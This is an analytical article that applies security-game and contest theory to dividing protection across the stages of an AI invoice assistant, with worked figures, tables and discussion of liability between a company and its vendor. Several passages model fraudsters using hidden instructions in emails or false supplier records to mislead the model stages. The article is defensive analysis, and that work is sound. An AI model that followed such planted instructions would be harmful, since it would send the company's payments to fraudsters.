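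Protection should sometimes be spread more widely against an attacker than against chance, and sometimes less widely. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) found that a defender facing chance should concentrate on the sites where money has the most effect, while a defender facing an adversary should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. In the invoice example, the company instead concentrates on fewer stages when it faces an attacker. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how much each addition of protection helps. In the paper's model, each extra dollar at a site works as well as the last, so a defender facing chance has no reason to move to another site while the first can still improve. In the invoice example, the benefit at each stage shrinks as the engineer works on it.

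They also note that neither of their solutions matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally. In the example, dividing the time in proportion to the unprotected losses works almost perfectly against random failures but leaves the largest loss at $60,700, a problem that a company would miss if it looked only at its average loss.

### Facing both attackers and accidents

The best division against an attacker raises the average loss from random failures from $37,100 to $42,200. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common observing attackers are. If they cause a share s of the incidents and the rest are random, the expected loss per incident is

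(1 − s) × average loss + s × largest loss

When s is about 20%, the two best divisions in the table both cost about $42,400 per incident. A compromise of 1.38 weeks on the planner, 0.31 on the executor and 0.30 on the reader lowers that to $40,900. Even a modest share of observing attackers justifies moving some time from the reader to the planner, so the company can make that decision without knowing s exactly.

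A compromise also protects the company against errors in its estimates. Suppose an attack on the reader would cost $60,000 instead of the estimated $40,000. If the company had left the reader unprotected, its largest loss would be $60,000, although the best division for the true figures would have reduced it to $45,400. The company should check its loss estimate for a stage with particular care before leaving that stage unprotected.

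### When the attacker's gain differs from the company's loss

An attacker may choose a stage because it is cheap to attack, even if attacking another stage would do more damage. The earlier estimates for the invoice assistant assumed ten fraudulent emails a month and one attack through the supplier records. Suppose the emails come from outsiders, who would have to pay $10,000 for a stolen supplier password each time they attacked through the records, and the one records attack comes from a supplier who already has access.

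Before the company adds any permissions, each emailed fraud earns the outsiders an average of 5% of $88,000, or $4,400. Each attack through the supplier records earns them an average of $13,200, or $3,200 after the cost of the password, so they use email. If the company halves the reader's attack success rate, email earns them only $2,200 and they start buying passwords. All 11 monthly attacks then come through the supplier records, so the more robust reader raises the company's expected loss through the two routes from $57,200 a month to $145,200.

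The company can avoid this by protecting the supplier records first. A phone call that stops 80% of the attacks there would reduce the attacker's average gain to $2,640, which is less than the price of a password. The outsiders would then keep using email, so halving the reader's attack success rate would have its full effect, and the expected loss would fall to $24,640 a month. When the attacker's gains differ from the company's losses, the company therefore has to predict the attacker's choice from the attacker's gains and costs, then calculate the damage from its own losses.

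In this version of the game, if the company reduced the reader's attack success rate to about 3.6%, outsiders would gain $3,200 from either route. The company would lose about $45,000 a month if they all kept using email and about $145,000 if they all switched. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) introduced free software for problems in which one party must anticipate another's best response. The software assumes that the second party breaks ties in the first party's favor, so a company that used it should change the solution slightly to make the attacker strictly prefer the less damaging route.

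### Series and parallel systems

The equalising rule applies when an attacker needs to defeat only one stage. In *Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values*, Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani (2005) combined game theory with reliability theory to find the best defences for series and parallel systems. They show that the best division depends on the system's structure, how much protection each dollar buys, and the attacker's goals and constraints. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, describes their model as one where the defender of a series system makes the expected damage equal across the components under attack. A component that is easier to attack can deserve more money than a more valuable one.

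In a parallel system, the attacker has to defeat every component. Suppose that the invoice company redesigned its pipeline so that a fraudulent payment went through only if the fraudster misled all three stages separately. If each unprotected stage always fell to an attack, and protection worked as in the earlier example, the chance of success would be

exp(−0.5x₁) × exp(−x₂) × exp(−2x₃) = exp(−0.5x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃)

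where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the weeks spent on the planner, executor and reader. A week on the reader now does four times as much as a week on the planner, so the reader should get both weeks. This reduces the chance of success to 1.8%, compared with 31% for the division that was best when one stage was enough. The stage that deserved nothing in the series system deserves everything in the parallel one. But the calculation assumes that the stages fail independently, and a single hidden instruction might mislead all three.

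*Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) studies protection that makes an attack more expensive rather than less likely to succeed. The attacker tries components one at a time, in the order with the lowest expected cost, and the defender tries to maximize that cost.

Suppose it costs a fraudster $1,000 to attack either the reader or the planner, and the attack succeeds 50% of the time at the reader and 25% at the planner. In a series system, the fraudster stops after one success. Starting with the reader costs an average of $1,000 + 0.50 × $1,000 = $1,500, while starting with the planner costs $1,750, so the fraudster starts with the reader. Making the attack on the reader a dollar more expensive raises the expected cost by a dollar. Doing the same at the planner raises it by only 50 cents, because the fraudster attacks the planner only if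 the first attack fails, which happens half the time.

If each dollar spent protecting a stage makes attacking it a dollar more expensive, the company should spend its first $1,000 on the reader. The cost of an attack divided by its chance of success is then $4,000 at both stages, so they are equally attractive to the attacker. To keep them equal, the company should split any further spending two to one in favour of the reader. This is the same equalising rule with a different measure of attractiveness.

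In a parallel system, the fraudster has to succeed at both stages and gives up after one failure. Starting with the planner costs the fraudster an expected $1,250, compared with $1,500 for starting with the reader. It is cheaper because an attack on the planner is more likely to fail, and the fraudster then avoids paying for a second attack. The company should therefore strengthen the planner first, although it is already the more robust stage.

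Azaiez and Bier derive these rules for the case where a dollar of protection adds the same amount to the cost of an attack at every component. If protection is much cheaper at a moderately attractive component, a small budget may be better spent there. They also say that their model may not suit computer attacks, which can cost the attacker almost nothing. This limitation applies to fraudulent emails, because the company can hardly make another email expensive to send. The model is much better suited to attacks that require a stolen password or a bribed employee.

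Their attacker also never returns to a component after moving on. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026), the attacker can switch between the available controls at any time, based on how often it has failed at each. According to the paper, a defender who assumes a simpler pattern of attack can do much worse. Very strict controls delay attackers but also make the system hard for legitimate users to use, so the defender has a reason to limit how strict they are.

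### Assigning language models in a security game

Kim, Choo and colleagues propose using security games to decide which language model should handle which task. The defender has a limited supply of models that differ in ability, reliability, speed and cost. The targets are tasks, such as writing code or processing sensitive data, or whole fields, such as law and medicine. An attack can be a malicious prompt that exploits a task given to a weaker model, or an ordinary failure that the defender treats as if an opponent had chosen the worst place for it. The defender assigns models to tasks expecting attacks and failures to occur where protection is weakest.

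The proposal isn't backed by an experiment. Kim, Choo and colleagues cite the record of security games elsewhere, including patrol planning for Los Angeles International Airport, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard, and savings of over $100 million for the US government. But the usual security game assumes that the payoffs from an attack depend only on the target and its own protection. This roughly holds for airport terminals, where a patrol at one has little effect on the damage an attacker could do at another.

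That assumption often fails in a pipeline. In Wang and Mannby's forgery tests, for example, a strong orchestrator reduced the damage from an attack on a weaker reader.

Kim, Choo and colleagues acknowledge this obstacle. Some failures appear only when models interact, and others are subtle or delayed, so the payoffs can shift quickly. The defender often doesn't know how each model will fail on each task and has to learn this while the system is in use. The range of possible tasks is also open-ended, unlike an airport's fixed list of terminals.

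The invoice company has an easier problem, because its pipeline has only three stages and one kind of task. With two candidate models, there are eight ways to fill the stages. The company can run attack tests at every stage for each affordable combination, record the largest expected loss for each, and choose the combination with the lowest figure. This takes at most 24 sets of tests and directly measures how one stage affects another. The tests should include new attacks on each combination, since an attacker who observes the pipeline would adapt to its models.

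### When to randomise protection

Randomising can help when protection is all-or-nothing and the attacker can learn each stage's chance of being protected but not which stage is protected. Suppose the company can afford a robust model for only one stage, where it reduces the loss from an attack by 80%. The unprotected losses are again $100,000, $60,000 and $40,000. If the robust model is always in the planner stage, the fraudster attacks the executor and the company loses $60,000.

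The company could instead choose a stage at random for each invoice, giving the robust model to the planner 69% of the time and to the executor 31% of the time. An attack on either stage then costs an average of $45,000. The reader still never gets the robust model, because an attack there costs only $40,000 without it. By randomising, the company reduces its largest expected loss by a quarter without buying anything more.

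The gain disappears if the fraudster can see each choice before attacking. The fraudster would attack the planner or the executor, whichever lacked the robust model. The average loss would be $72,500, more than the loss from always protecting the planner.

Randomising is also harmful when the company can divide protection and each additional week achieves less than the last. Tossing a coin to decide whether the planner or the executor gets both weeks of the engineer's time would leave average losses of $68,400 at the planner and $34,100 at the executor. Giving each stage one week would leave losses of $60,700 at the planner and $22,100 at the executor.

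In practice, software can randomise the model assignment by choosing the models separately for each invoice. This works well against fraudulent emails, because the sender has to finish writing the email before the software chooses. The software should use a random number that the sender can't influence, and the assistant's replies shouldn't reveal which models it used.

But switching models makes the pipeline harder to test. Some pairs of models work badly together, so the company has to measure ordinary performance for every assignment it might use. Randomly assigning a bad pair could damage ordinary work more than most fraud would. Running the robust model as the executor may also cost several times as much as running it as the planner, so the company has to calculate its average cost from the probability of each assignment.

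Repeated attacks reduce the benefit further. Suppose an attack on the planner succeeds 50% of the time against the ordinary model and 10% against the robust one. If the planner uses the robust model for 69% of invoices, each attempt succeeds 22.5% of the time on average. A fraudster who makes ten independent attempts then has a 92% chance of at least one success, compared with 65% if the planner always used the robust model. Randomising is therefore a poor choice where a single success would be disastrous.

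Staff checks are easier to randomise than models are. Kim, Choo and colleagues recommend random audits of training data because an attacker who learns even part of a fixed pattern can avoid it. Likewise, if staff check every payment above $50,000 and nothing below, a fraudster will send a bill for $49,000.

The equalising rule gives a better schedule. Suppose a check always detects fraud, and the company wants to limit a fraudster's average gain to $20,000 per invoice. Staff can skip payments up to $20,000. For a larger amount A, they should check a random share 1 − $20,000/A, which is half of the $40,000 payments and three-quarters of the $80,000 ones. Every fraudulent invoice above $20,000 then has the same expected gain, so the fraudster can't do better by changing the amount. If staff don't have enough time for these checks, the company has to raise the $20,000 limit until they do.

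## Dividing protection when the attacker cannot see it

An outsider who has never tested the invoice assistant doesn't know which stages the company has protected, and the company doesn't know which stage the outsider will attack or with how much effort. Economists model this as a contest in which each side commits its resources without seeing the other's choice.

### Two rules for winning a contest

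A contest success function calculates each side's chance of winning from the resources both sides commit. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, describe the two most prominent forms. Under the auction rule, the side that commits more always wins. Under the lottery rule, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total resources committed. If the company spends three days protecting a stage and a fraudster spends one day attacking it, the company always holds the stage under the auction rule and holds it 75% of the time under the lottery rule.

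Both rules are special cases of one formula. If the defender commits x and the attacker commits y, the defender wins with probability

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

The lottery rule has r = 1. As r grows, luck matters less, and the formula approaches the auction rule. With r = 2, the company in the example would win 90% of the time.

Attacks on language models look more like lotteries, because the same hidden instruction can work on one run and fail on the next. A check in ordinary software, such as the list of approved accounts, is closer to the auction rule.

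### Holding every front under the lottery rule

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. The fronts form a series structure with an opponent. With many fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero, even if the defender has an advantage at each one. The defender also sometimes surrenders without any effort.

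Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, prove that the game has only one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Let V_D be the value to the defender of holding all n stages, and V_A the value to the attacker of breaking at least one. Both sides use up the resources they commit, whether they win or lose.

If V_D is at least (n − 1)V_A, the defender protects all stages equally and the attacker attacks them all equally. The defender holds each stage with probability V_D/(V_A + V_D). After subtracting the cost of protection, its average payoff is

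V_D × [V_D/(V_A + V_D)]ⁿ × [V_D − (n − 1)V_A]/(V_A + V_D)

If V_D is less than (n − 1)V_A, the defender's payoff is zero, and it protects all stages with probability V_D/[(n − 1)V_A] and none otherwise. If it never protected any, the attacker would need hardly any effort to win, and a little protection would become worthwhile again.

The attacker spreads its effort because each additional day at the same stage adds less to its chance of success than the last. Suppose the company has spent three days on each of its three stages, and the fraudster has three days to spend. The fraudster succeeds 50% of the time by spending all three days on one stage, and 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the time by spending one day on each.

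### Striking one target under the auction rule

By contrast, *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) shows that under the auction rule, the attacker strikes at most one stage of a series structure in every equilibrium. It chooses the stage at random and varies the strength of the attack. The defender protects either every stage or none.

The defender can make attacking several stages pointless by choosing one random level of protection and applying it to every stage. Suppose the level is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to V_A, the value of success to the attacker. An attacker who commits x resources to one stage then wins with probability x/V_A, so the average gain is x, equal to the resources committed. Adding a smaller attack on a second stage uses more resources without improving the chance of success, because any protection that fails against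 the smaller attack also fails against the larger one.

Under both rules, a defender still can't profitably hold many stages. Suppose a successful attack is worth $88,000 to the fraudster but costs the company $440,000, because the company also has to shut down the assistant and audit past payments. The table gives the company's payoff as a percentage of that $440,000.

| Exposed stages | Payoff, lottery rule | Chance of giving up, lottery rule | Payoff, auction rule | Chance of giving up, auction rule |
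|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 3 | 29% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 16% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 10 | 0% | 44% | 0% | 50% |

Giving up here means leaving the assistant unprotected and accepting the losses. A real company has better options that are not included in these models, such as removing the executor's access to the bank or redesigning the pipeline so that outsiders can reach fewer stages.

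Kovenock and Roberson's model also covers systems that combine series and parallel structures. They call a series structure a weakest-link network and a parallel structure a best-shot network. The attacker wins by defeating any one network. Under the auction rule, the defender's payoff is

V_D − V_A × E

or zero if this is negative. E measures how exposed the system is. Each target in a weakest-link network adds 1 to E, and a best-shot network of k targets adds only 1/k in total.

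With three stages in series, E is 3 and the company's payoff is $176,000. A fourth exposed stage would cut the payoff to $88,000. If the company instead had two readers and a fraudster had to mislead both, E would fall to 2.5 and the payoff would rise to $220,000, before the cost of running the second reader. The gain depends on whether the company can protect the readers separately, so two copies of one model might add little.

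Adding exposed stages also attracts more attacks. With these stakes, the fraudster attacks 60% of the time when the pipeline has three stages in series and 80% of the time when it has four. A company that counted only the attacks it had already seen would miss this effect.

### Many stages and a fixed budget

The company may have a fixed security budget that it can't spend on anything else. Games with fixed budgets go back to 1921, when the mathematician Émile Borel described what is now called the Colonel Blotto game. Two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans. The game is hard to solve, so researchers often use a variant called the General Lotto game, in which each side has to keep to its budget only on average.

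Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, restate the solution for a defender who must hold all n points under the auction rule. If the defender's budget is X and the attacker's is Y, the defender holds the system with probability

- 1 − nY/(2X), if X is at least nY
- X/(2nY), if X is less than nY

Defending n points against a budget of Y is exactly as hard as defending one point against a budget of nY. The defender draws a random amount and places that same amount on every point, and the attacker puts everything on one point chosen at random.

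Suppose the company has a budget of 10 and the fraudster a budget of 1.

| Exposed stages | Chance of holding with a budget of 10 | Budget needed for a 0.8 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 50 |

With four stages, the company has enough protection for an average of 2.5 per stage, so it draws a level at random between 0 and 5. An attack of strength 1 beats that level a fifth of the time, which gives the 0.8. The fraudster does equally well by saving up and attacking only 40% of the time, with an average strength of 2.5. Mixing attacks this way also stops the company from finding a better division.

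With 20 stages, the company can give each stage an average protection level of only 0.5. Its best strategy is to leave each stage unprotected half the time and give it a random level between 0 and 2 the other half. The company then wins half of the contests where it defends, or a quarter of all contests.

Secrecy accounts for much of the company's success. If the company always placed 2.5 on each of four stages and the fraudster knew this, the fraudster could save up, attack 40% of the time with slightly more than 2.5, and win every time. The chance of holding would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. Randomizing and hiding the same amount of protection halves the number of successful attacks. Paarporn and Marden likewise find that public protection is worth less per unit than hidden protection in a game where the defender's score is the total value of the contests it wins. By their formulas, a defender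 with a budget of 10 facing an attacker with a budget of 1 gets 95% of the total value if its protection is hidden and 90% if it is public.

### What another exposed stage costs

Adding a stage to the invoice assistant can improve its ordinary performance and still lose the company money. With budgets of 10 and 1, going from three exposed stages to four raises the chance of a successful attack from 15% to 20%. If the company faces one contest a month and loses $88,000 each time an attack succeeds, the extra stage costs $4,400 a month in expected fraud. At $5 of staff time per mishandled invoice, the stage would have to prevent 880 ordinary errors a month to offset that loss.

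Only stages that an attacker can use to cause harm count towards n. A verifier that can block payments but can't change them gives the fraudster no new way to steal money, although an attack on it could delay legitimate payments. If the verifier can also correct the account number, it becomes another stage to defend. Splitting the planner into two agents doesn't add an exposed stage if the second agent sees only records that outsiders can't influence.

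Removing an exposed stage can be cheaper than protecting it. With a budget of 10, cutting the number of exposed stages from four to three raises the chance of withstanding an attack from 0.80 to 0.85. If the company kept all four, it would need a budget of 13.3 to get the same result.

Some protection also covers every stage at once. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* calls this an infrastructure investment and gives the example of a military command centre that serves all battlefields. A pipeline's equivalent might be a filter that screens all incoming text. If each unit of protection from the filter costs as much as protecting two stages separately by one unit each, a budget of 10 buys an average of 5 units at every stage, however many there are. With eight stages, the chance of holding would rise from 0.6 to 0.9. This assumes that the filter works equally well at every stage, which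 the company would have to test.

### A laboratory test

The theory predicts that attackers will concentrate on one target under the auction rule and spread out evenly under the lottery rule. Kovenock and colleagues tested this with 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each round, an attacker and a defender divided tokens among four boxes without seeing each other's choices, and both lost whatever they spent. The defender won 200 tokens for holding all four boxes. The attacker's prize for taking at least one box was 40 tokens in half of the rounds and 80 in the other half.

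Half of the students played under each rule. Each student played 20 rounds with each prize, against a randomly chosen opponent each round, and switched between attacking and defending after ten rounds. The instructions avoided words such as "attack". The table shows how many boxes attackers put tokens in, and how often.

| Rule and attacker's prize | No box | One box | Two or three boxes | All four boxes | Prediction |
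|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, 40 | 28% | 61% | 5% | 6% | One box 80% of the time, otherwise none |
| Auction, 80 | 11% | 70% | 7% | 12% | Always one box |
| Lottery, 40 | 10% | 44% | 22% | 24% | Always all four, equally |
| Lottery, 80 | 5% | 46% | 17% | 32% | Always all four, equally |

An earlier version of the study, *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010), summarised these results by saying that attackers chose a single target more than 80% of the time under the auction rule and almost 45% of the time under the lottery rule. The first figure includes rounds without any attack, so the two aren't directly comparable. Attackers targeted exactly one box in 61% to 70% of auction rounds and 44% to 46% of lottery rounds. They targeted at most one in 81% to 89% of auction rounds and 51% to 54% of lottery rounds. The rule affected behaviour,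 but less than the original comparison suggests.

The researchers think students naturally concentrated on the number of boxes they needed to win, which was one. This habit happens to be right under the auction rule, so the close match between behavior and theory there is weaker evidence that the students reasoned as the theory assumes. Under the lottery rule, the mistake may not have reduced their earnings much. When the researchers excluded players who spent far too much, attacks on one box earned an average of 3.8 tokens with the smaller prize, and attacks on all four earned 6.7. When they included every player, the averages were 2.8 and 3.1.

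Defenders came closer to the predictions. Under the lottery rule, they covered all four boxes 92% of the time with the smaller prize and 84% with the larger one. But they often overspent. In lottery rounds with the larger prize, they spent an average of 19.3 tokens per box instead of the predicted 13.1, and lost 14.1 tokens per round, which they could have avoided by giving up.

The experiment suggests that people attacking the invoice company will often concentrate on one stage even when spreading out would work better. The boxes in the experiment were identical, so it doesn't show that attackers would choose at random between stages that differ. A real fraudster will probably start with the reader, since anyone can send it an email.

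### Which assumptions fit a pipeline

A budget that has to hold only on average suits some kinds of protection, such as checking invoices. The company can decide at random how thoroughly to check each invoice, as long as the monthly total stays within budget. This kind of budget doesn't suit an engineer's work to harden a stage, because the company can't redo that work at a new random strength for every invoice.

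The assumption matters a lot on the attacker's side. If the fraudster could never commit more than 1 to an attack, the company could put 2.5 on each of four stages and always win under the auction rule. With ten stages, it could put 1 on each and still always win if ties go to the defender, whereas the Lotto formula gives only 0.5. Paarporn and Marden note that average and strict budgets give similar results with ten or more contests, but they are comparing games in which players add up the contests they win. The figures 0.8 and 0.6 are therefore estimates for an attacker who can save up for a stronger attack, such as a gang that works for months on one target.

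The models also let both sides divide their resources as finely as they like. *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) studies what happens when one side can commit to only one contest at a time. Its example has three contests worth a half, a third and a sixth of the total value. With equal budgets, a player secures 70% of that value against this restricted opponent, compared with 50% against an unrestricted one. When the restricted player's budget is small, it chooses the least valuable contest 55% of the time, because its opponent puts more resources into the other two.

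Such a restriction wouldn't weaken an attacker who needs only one success, since that attacker already targets one stage at a time, but it could ruin the defender. If the company could protect only one stage, and unprotected stages fell to any attack, a fraudster would always win by making a small attempt at two stages. Real models have some resistance without extra protection, so the outcome would be less extreme. But a company that can afford a robust model for only one stage shouldn't expect the success rates in the Lotto table.

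The stages of a real pipeline are also unequal. The Lotto formula treats every breach as equally bad and every stage as equally easy to attack, but an attack on the invoice assistant's planner may do far more damage than one on its reader. Equal protection is therefore a reasonable starting point only if the company knows little about how its stages differ.

Finally, the models cover only a single contest. If the company wins each of 12 independent monthly contests with probability 0.8, it has only a 7% chance of getting through the year without a loss. A fraudster who attacks repeatedly can also learn which stages are weak. Frequently changing the random level makes this harder, but the fraudster will eventually detect lasting differences between the stages. The company should then treat the fraudster as an observing attacker and return to making the protected stages equally attractive.

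### Unequal protection against different attacks

*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, August 2026) relaxes the assumption that all protection is alike. The defender has several kinds of protection, each with its own budget and effectiveness against each type of attack. The attacker has a separate budget Yᵢ for each type of attack and still needs only one success.

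Let zᵢ be the average effective protection against attack type i, meaning the amount of each resource assigned to it multiplied by that resource's effectiveness. The defender divides its resources to minimise

α = Y₁/z₁ + Y₂/z₂ + … + Yₙ/zₙ

The defender can then succeed with a probability of at least 1 − α/2 if α is 1 or less, and 1/(2α) otherwise. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove that this is the exact value for two types of attack when one resource works against only one type and the other works against both. In a numerical test with five types, the lower and upper limits on the defender's success differed by less than 0.00000003.

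Suppose the invoice company faces hidden instructions in emails, with an attack budget of 3, and false supplier records, with an attack budget of 1. It has 4 units of email filtering, which doesn't protect against false records, and 6 units of staff checks, which are fully effective on the records and 80% as effective on emails. If the staff check only the records, α is 3/4 + 1/6 = 0.92 and the company holds 54% of the time. The best division moves 38% of the staff checks to emails, which lowers α to 0.78 and raises the chance of holding to 61%.

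If the company has only one kind of protection and it works equally well against every type of attack, the same formula gives each type a share proportional to the square root of its budget. An attack type with nine times the budget of another should get three times the protection. Dividing protection in direct proportion to budget would give too little to the type with the smaller budget.

The extension keeps the average budgets, the single contest and the rule that the stronger side wins. It also assumes that the attacker can't move resources from one type of attack to another. That assumption may hold for a gang that only knows how to write deceptive emails, but it fails for the outsiders who start buying supplier passwords once email pays less.

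## When different parties own the stages

So far the invoice company has owned every stage, so it could spend each dollar where it helped most. Suppose it now rents its reader from a vendor and runs the planner and executor itself. Reliability then becomes a public good, because both parties benefit from it no matter who pays. The company avoids wrong payments when the vendor prevents errors, and the vendor is less likely to lose a customer when the company prevents them. Each party pays the full cost of its own work but receives only part of the benefit, so each may do too little to prevent errors. Separate teams within one firm can face the same problem if each has its own budget.

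### What each party chooses

Varian gives each party i a value vᵢ from a working system and a cost cᵢ per unit of effort xᵢ. The party's payoff is

vᵢ × P(F) − cᵢxᵢ

where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts, depending on the rule. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own effort. The social optimum is the set of efforts that maximises the parties' combined payoff.

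As an example with invented figures, let P = 1 − exp(−F). In thousands of dollars a month, a working pipeline is worth 10 to the company and 4 to the vendor, and a unit of effort costs the company 1 and the vendor 2. A party working alone would add effort until the next unit was worth only what it cost. This happens at x = ln(v/c), where v is the pipeline's value to that party and c is the party's cost per unit of effort. The company would stop at 2.30 units, for a success rate of 0.90, and the vendor at 0.69 units, for a rate of 0.50.

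| Rule | Efforts in equilibrium (company, vendor) | Success rate | Efforts at the optimum | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2.30, 0 | 0.90 | 2.64, 0 | 0.93 |
| Weakest link | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.54, 1.54 | 0.79 |
| Best shot | 2.30, 0 | 0.90 | 2.64, 0 | 0.93 |

Total effort would apply if both parties could improve the same filter for incoming invoices. The party with the higher benefit-cost ratio, v/c, does all the work, and the other free rides. The company's ratio is 10 and the vendor's is 2, so the company does the work. Once it has put in 2.30 units of effort, the vendor has no reason to add more, because another unit would be worth only 0.4 to the vendor and would cost it 2. The company stops too early because it ignores the vendor's benefit. At the optimum, the party with the lowest cost continues until the combined benefit of another unit to both parties equals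 its cost, so 14 × exp(−x) = 1 and x ≈ 2.64.

The party with the higher unit cost can also end up doing all the work. If the company's unit cost were 2 and the vendor's were 1, the company would still have the higher ratio, 5 to the vendor's 4, so it would do everything, although the vendor could do it at half the cost.

The weakest-link rule would apply if each party had to harden its own stage and the worse stage decided the result. Neither party gains by exceeding the other's effort, so any equal pair of efforts from 0 to 0.69 is an equilibrium. Varian treats the highest as the likely outcome because both parties prefer it. The vendor, which has the lower benefit-cost ratio, therefore limits the whole system to 0.50. The optimum is lower than under total effort because both parties must put in effort for each improvement.

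In this example, too little effort leaves the parties' combined payoff about $1,460 a month below the optimum under the weakest link, compared with $64 under total effort. The loss is larger under the weakest link because the company can't compensate for the vendor's lack of interest by working harder on its own stages.

### A second equilibrium under best shot

The best-shot rule would apply if each party built its own filter and only the better one counted. Varian treats this case as equivalent to total effort, where the party with the higher benefit-cost ratio provides all the effort. That is correct for the figures above, but he omits a second equilibrium that can appear when the ratios are closer.

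Suppose the company values success at 10, the vendor values it at 9, and both have unit costs of 1. If the vendor builds a filter with an effort of ln 9, or 2.20, the success rate is 0.889 and the company gets 8.89 without doing anything. To improve on that filter, the company would have to build a better one from scratch. Its best choice would be an effort of 2.30, which would leave it with 10 × 0.90 − 2.30 = 6.70. The company therefore does nothing, and the vendor, which has the lower ratio of value to cost, provides all the effort.

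This wouldn't be an equilibrium under total effort, because the company could add 0.11 to the vendor's work and the vendor would then do less. Under best shot, a small addition has no effect. If the company's ratio is 10, the second equilibrium exists whenever the vendor's ratio is above about 3. Two parties that each expect the other to build the filter could also end up without one, so they should agree in advance who will build it.

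### More parties, and who moves first

Varian concludes that as more parties with varying costs join, systems become more reliable under total effort and less reliable under the weakest link. Suppose that every party values the system at 10. With two parties, whose unit costs are 1 and 2, the success rate is 0.90 under total effort and 0.80 under the weakest link. Adding a third party with a unit cost of 5 lowers the weakest-link rate to 0.50. It doesn't change the total-effort rate, because the party with the lowest cost still does all the work.

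If identical parties settle on the highest weakest-link equilibrium, they reach the optimum, however many of them there are. The loss in the company's case comes from the difference between its benefit-cost ratio and the vendor's. Under total effort, the combined effort of identical parties stays the same as their number grows, although the optimum rises. With a value of 10 and a unit cost of 1 for each party, the success rate stays at 0.90, while the optimum is 0.95 for two parties and 0.99 for ten.

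The order of decisions also matters, because a party that commits first can do nothing and leave the work to the other if the other party can see its choice. If the vendor's unit cost falls from 2 to 1, its benefit-cost ratio rises to 4. A company that moves first then gets 10 × 0.75 = 7.50 by leaving everything to the vendor, compared with 6.70 by doing the work itself. The vendor's greater efficiency therefore lowers the success rate from 0.90 to 0.75. Varian's remedy under total effort is to have the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first. That party will do nothing, and the other will then do the full 2.30.

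In the weakest-link case, moving in sequence can only help. The first party knows that the second will match its effort up to a limit, so the parties reach the highest equilibrium instead of a worse one. Moving in sequence doesn't raise that equilibrium, which is still 0.50 in the example.

### Who should pay when the system fails

Under strict liability, a party pays for a failure however careful it was. For total effort, Varian recommends charging the party that can reduce failures most cheaply an amount equal to the other parties' losses. In the example, that party is the company, even though it is the customer. If it has to pay the vendor 4 whenever the pipeline fails, its payoff is 10P − 4(1 − P) − x, and its best effort is the optimal 2.64. (Varian's printed formula adds the charge instead of subtracting it, but his result is correct.) The vendor receives 4 whether or not the pipeline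 works, so it makes no effort, which is also optimal.

The same arrangement fails under the weakest link. If the vendor has to compensate the company in full, paying 10 after every failure, the company has no reason to protect its own stages. Its effort falls to zero, and the pipeline then fails whatever the vendor does.

Making both parties pay fines to a regulator avoids this problem but can push the success rate above the optimum. If each fine equals the other party's loss, the highest equilibrium has a success rate of 0.86, compared with an optimum of 0.79. Each party now takes account of the other's benefit but still ignores the other's cost of matching its effort.

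Varian solves the weakest-link case with a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of due care, here an effort of 1.54 from each party. If the system fails, a party that fell short of the standard pays the other's loss, and a party that met it owes nothing. If either the company or the vendor meets the standard, the other's best choice is to meet it too. Other equilibria remain, but both parties know from the standard which one to expect.

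The standard raises the company's payoff by about $2,010 a month and lowers the vendor's by about $550. The vendor would therefore want a higher fee before accepting the standard, and the company could easily afford to pay it.

The vendor doesn't need to be liable for the company's whole loss. In this example, it would comply even if the contract capped its liability at $1,300 of the company's $10,000 loss, because it would owe nothing if it met the standard but could owe the full $1,300 if it fell just short. A low cap can therefore still give the vendor good incentives if the contract also sets a clear standard.

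### When parties can limit their own losses

A party can also spend money to limit its own loss from a failure instead of preventing the failure. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, call this self-insurance and give backups as an example. The invoice company could delay each payment for two days to give itself time to cancel a fraudulent one. Unlike protection, which helps every party, self-insurance helps only the party that buys it.

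In their model, party i chooses a protection level eᵢ and a self-insurance level sᵢ, each between 0 and 1. Its expected cost is

pL(1 − sᵢ)(1 − H) + b × eᵢ + c × sᵢ

where p is the chance of an attack, L the loss, b the cost of full protection, c the cost of full self-insurance, and H the joint protection level. Suppose that pL is 10, b is 2 and c is 4 for every party.

Under total effort, H is the average of the protection levels, so each of N parties gains only 10/N from its own full protection. That gain exceeds the cost of 2 with three parties but not with six. Six parties would still do best as a group if they all protected fully, since each would save 10 at a cost of 2. Even three parties might not all protect. If the other two self-insure, a party that protects alone pays 2 and still expects to lose 6.7, so it does better by paying 4 to self-insure.

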